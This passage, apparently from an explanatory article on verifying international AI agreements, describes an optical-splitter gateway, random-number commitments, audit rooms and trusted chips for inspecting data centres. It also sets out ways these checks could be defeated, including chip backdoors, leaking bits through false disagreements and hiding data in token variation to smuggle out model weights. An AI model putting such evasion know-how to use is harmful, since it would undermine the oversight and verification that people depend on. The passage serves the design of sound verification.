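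The key part is an optical splitter. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics to corrupt, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for a data centre's traffic uses splitters like this:

1. The inspector's device hashes the traffic entering and leaving the data centre.
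2. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything that device sends out. The host calculates the same hashes and looks for anything extra.
3. The host's device sends the hashes on with a fresh light signal and its own timing, which removes messages hidden in either.
4. Another splitter lets the inspector confirm that the host did not change the hashes.

Network traffic also contains numbers that have to be random, and whoever picks them could hide data in them. So the host and the inspector each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, writing a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the host's number is 0110 and the inspector's is 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picks at random.

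Inspectors later choose hashes at random to audit. The host takes the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre, where the host, the inspector and a third party each have a computer that re-runs the work. A verdict leaves the room only if all three computers get the same result.

Re-running AI work requires fast chips, which the inspector may have to buy from a suspect maker. Cankaya proposes using a small trusted chip to control each fast one. The small chip passes on the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, so the fast chip can't copy it. Every Nvidia chip could have the same backdoor, so the three computers should use chips from different makers.

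A corrupt computer could also produce false disagreements to leak information to its maker, one bit per disagreement. Cankaya therefore proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if either side exceeds it. A false disagreement here delays an audit, whereas with paired processors it stops the AI chip.

Nobody has yet built the gateway, and even with one in place, a host could get information past it. AI replies vary slightly even when the inputs are the same, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that always gives identical replies to identical inputs could prevent most of this leakage.

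The design also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that no other cable, radio signal or power line carries data out of the building. Even then, the gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving, and does not directly prevent the work. It also covers only data centres the inspectors know about.

### What the two sides still share

The paired processors still need an enclosure that both sides accept, to protect the part that compares their outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to get through both. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's AI chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Cankaya relies instead on a guarded building and on optical parts that either side can take to a laboratory.

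The comparison step is also shared, and if one bloc built the only comparator, that bloc could rig it to report a match. Cankaya avoids this by having each side compare the outputs on its own computer and letting either side block the release.

A shared specification is harder to avoid. An American chip and a Chinese chip that both followed the Dual_EC standard would have matched perfectly, and anyone with the master key could have predicted the output of both. The chips that Mavroudis and colleagues use have a similar weakness, because they all depend on the same code and mathematical settings, though both sides can at least review these with their own tools.

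These designs assume that a state shouldn't rely on a rival's trust anchor. Verification could still be possible because it wouldn't depend on a single maker's chip. Each side would still need some chip it can trust, though that chip can be simple and slow. Cankaya's version also requires governments to let a rival's equipment and inspectors into their most sensitive data centres, which a government might refuse even if it had no doubts about the chips.
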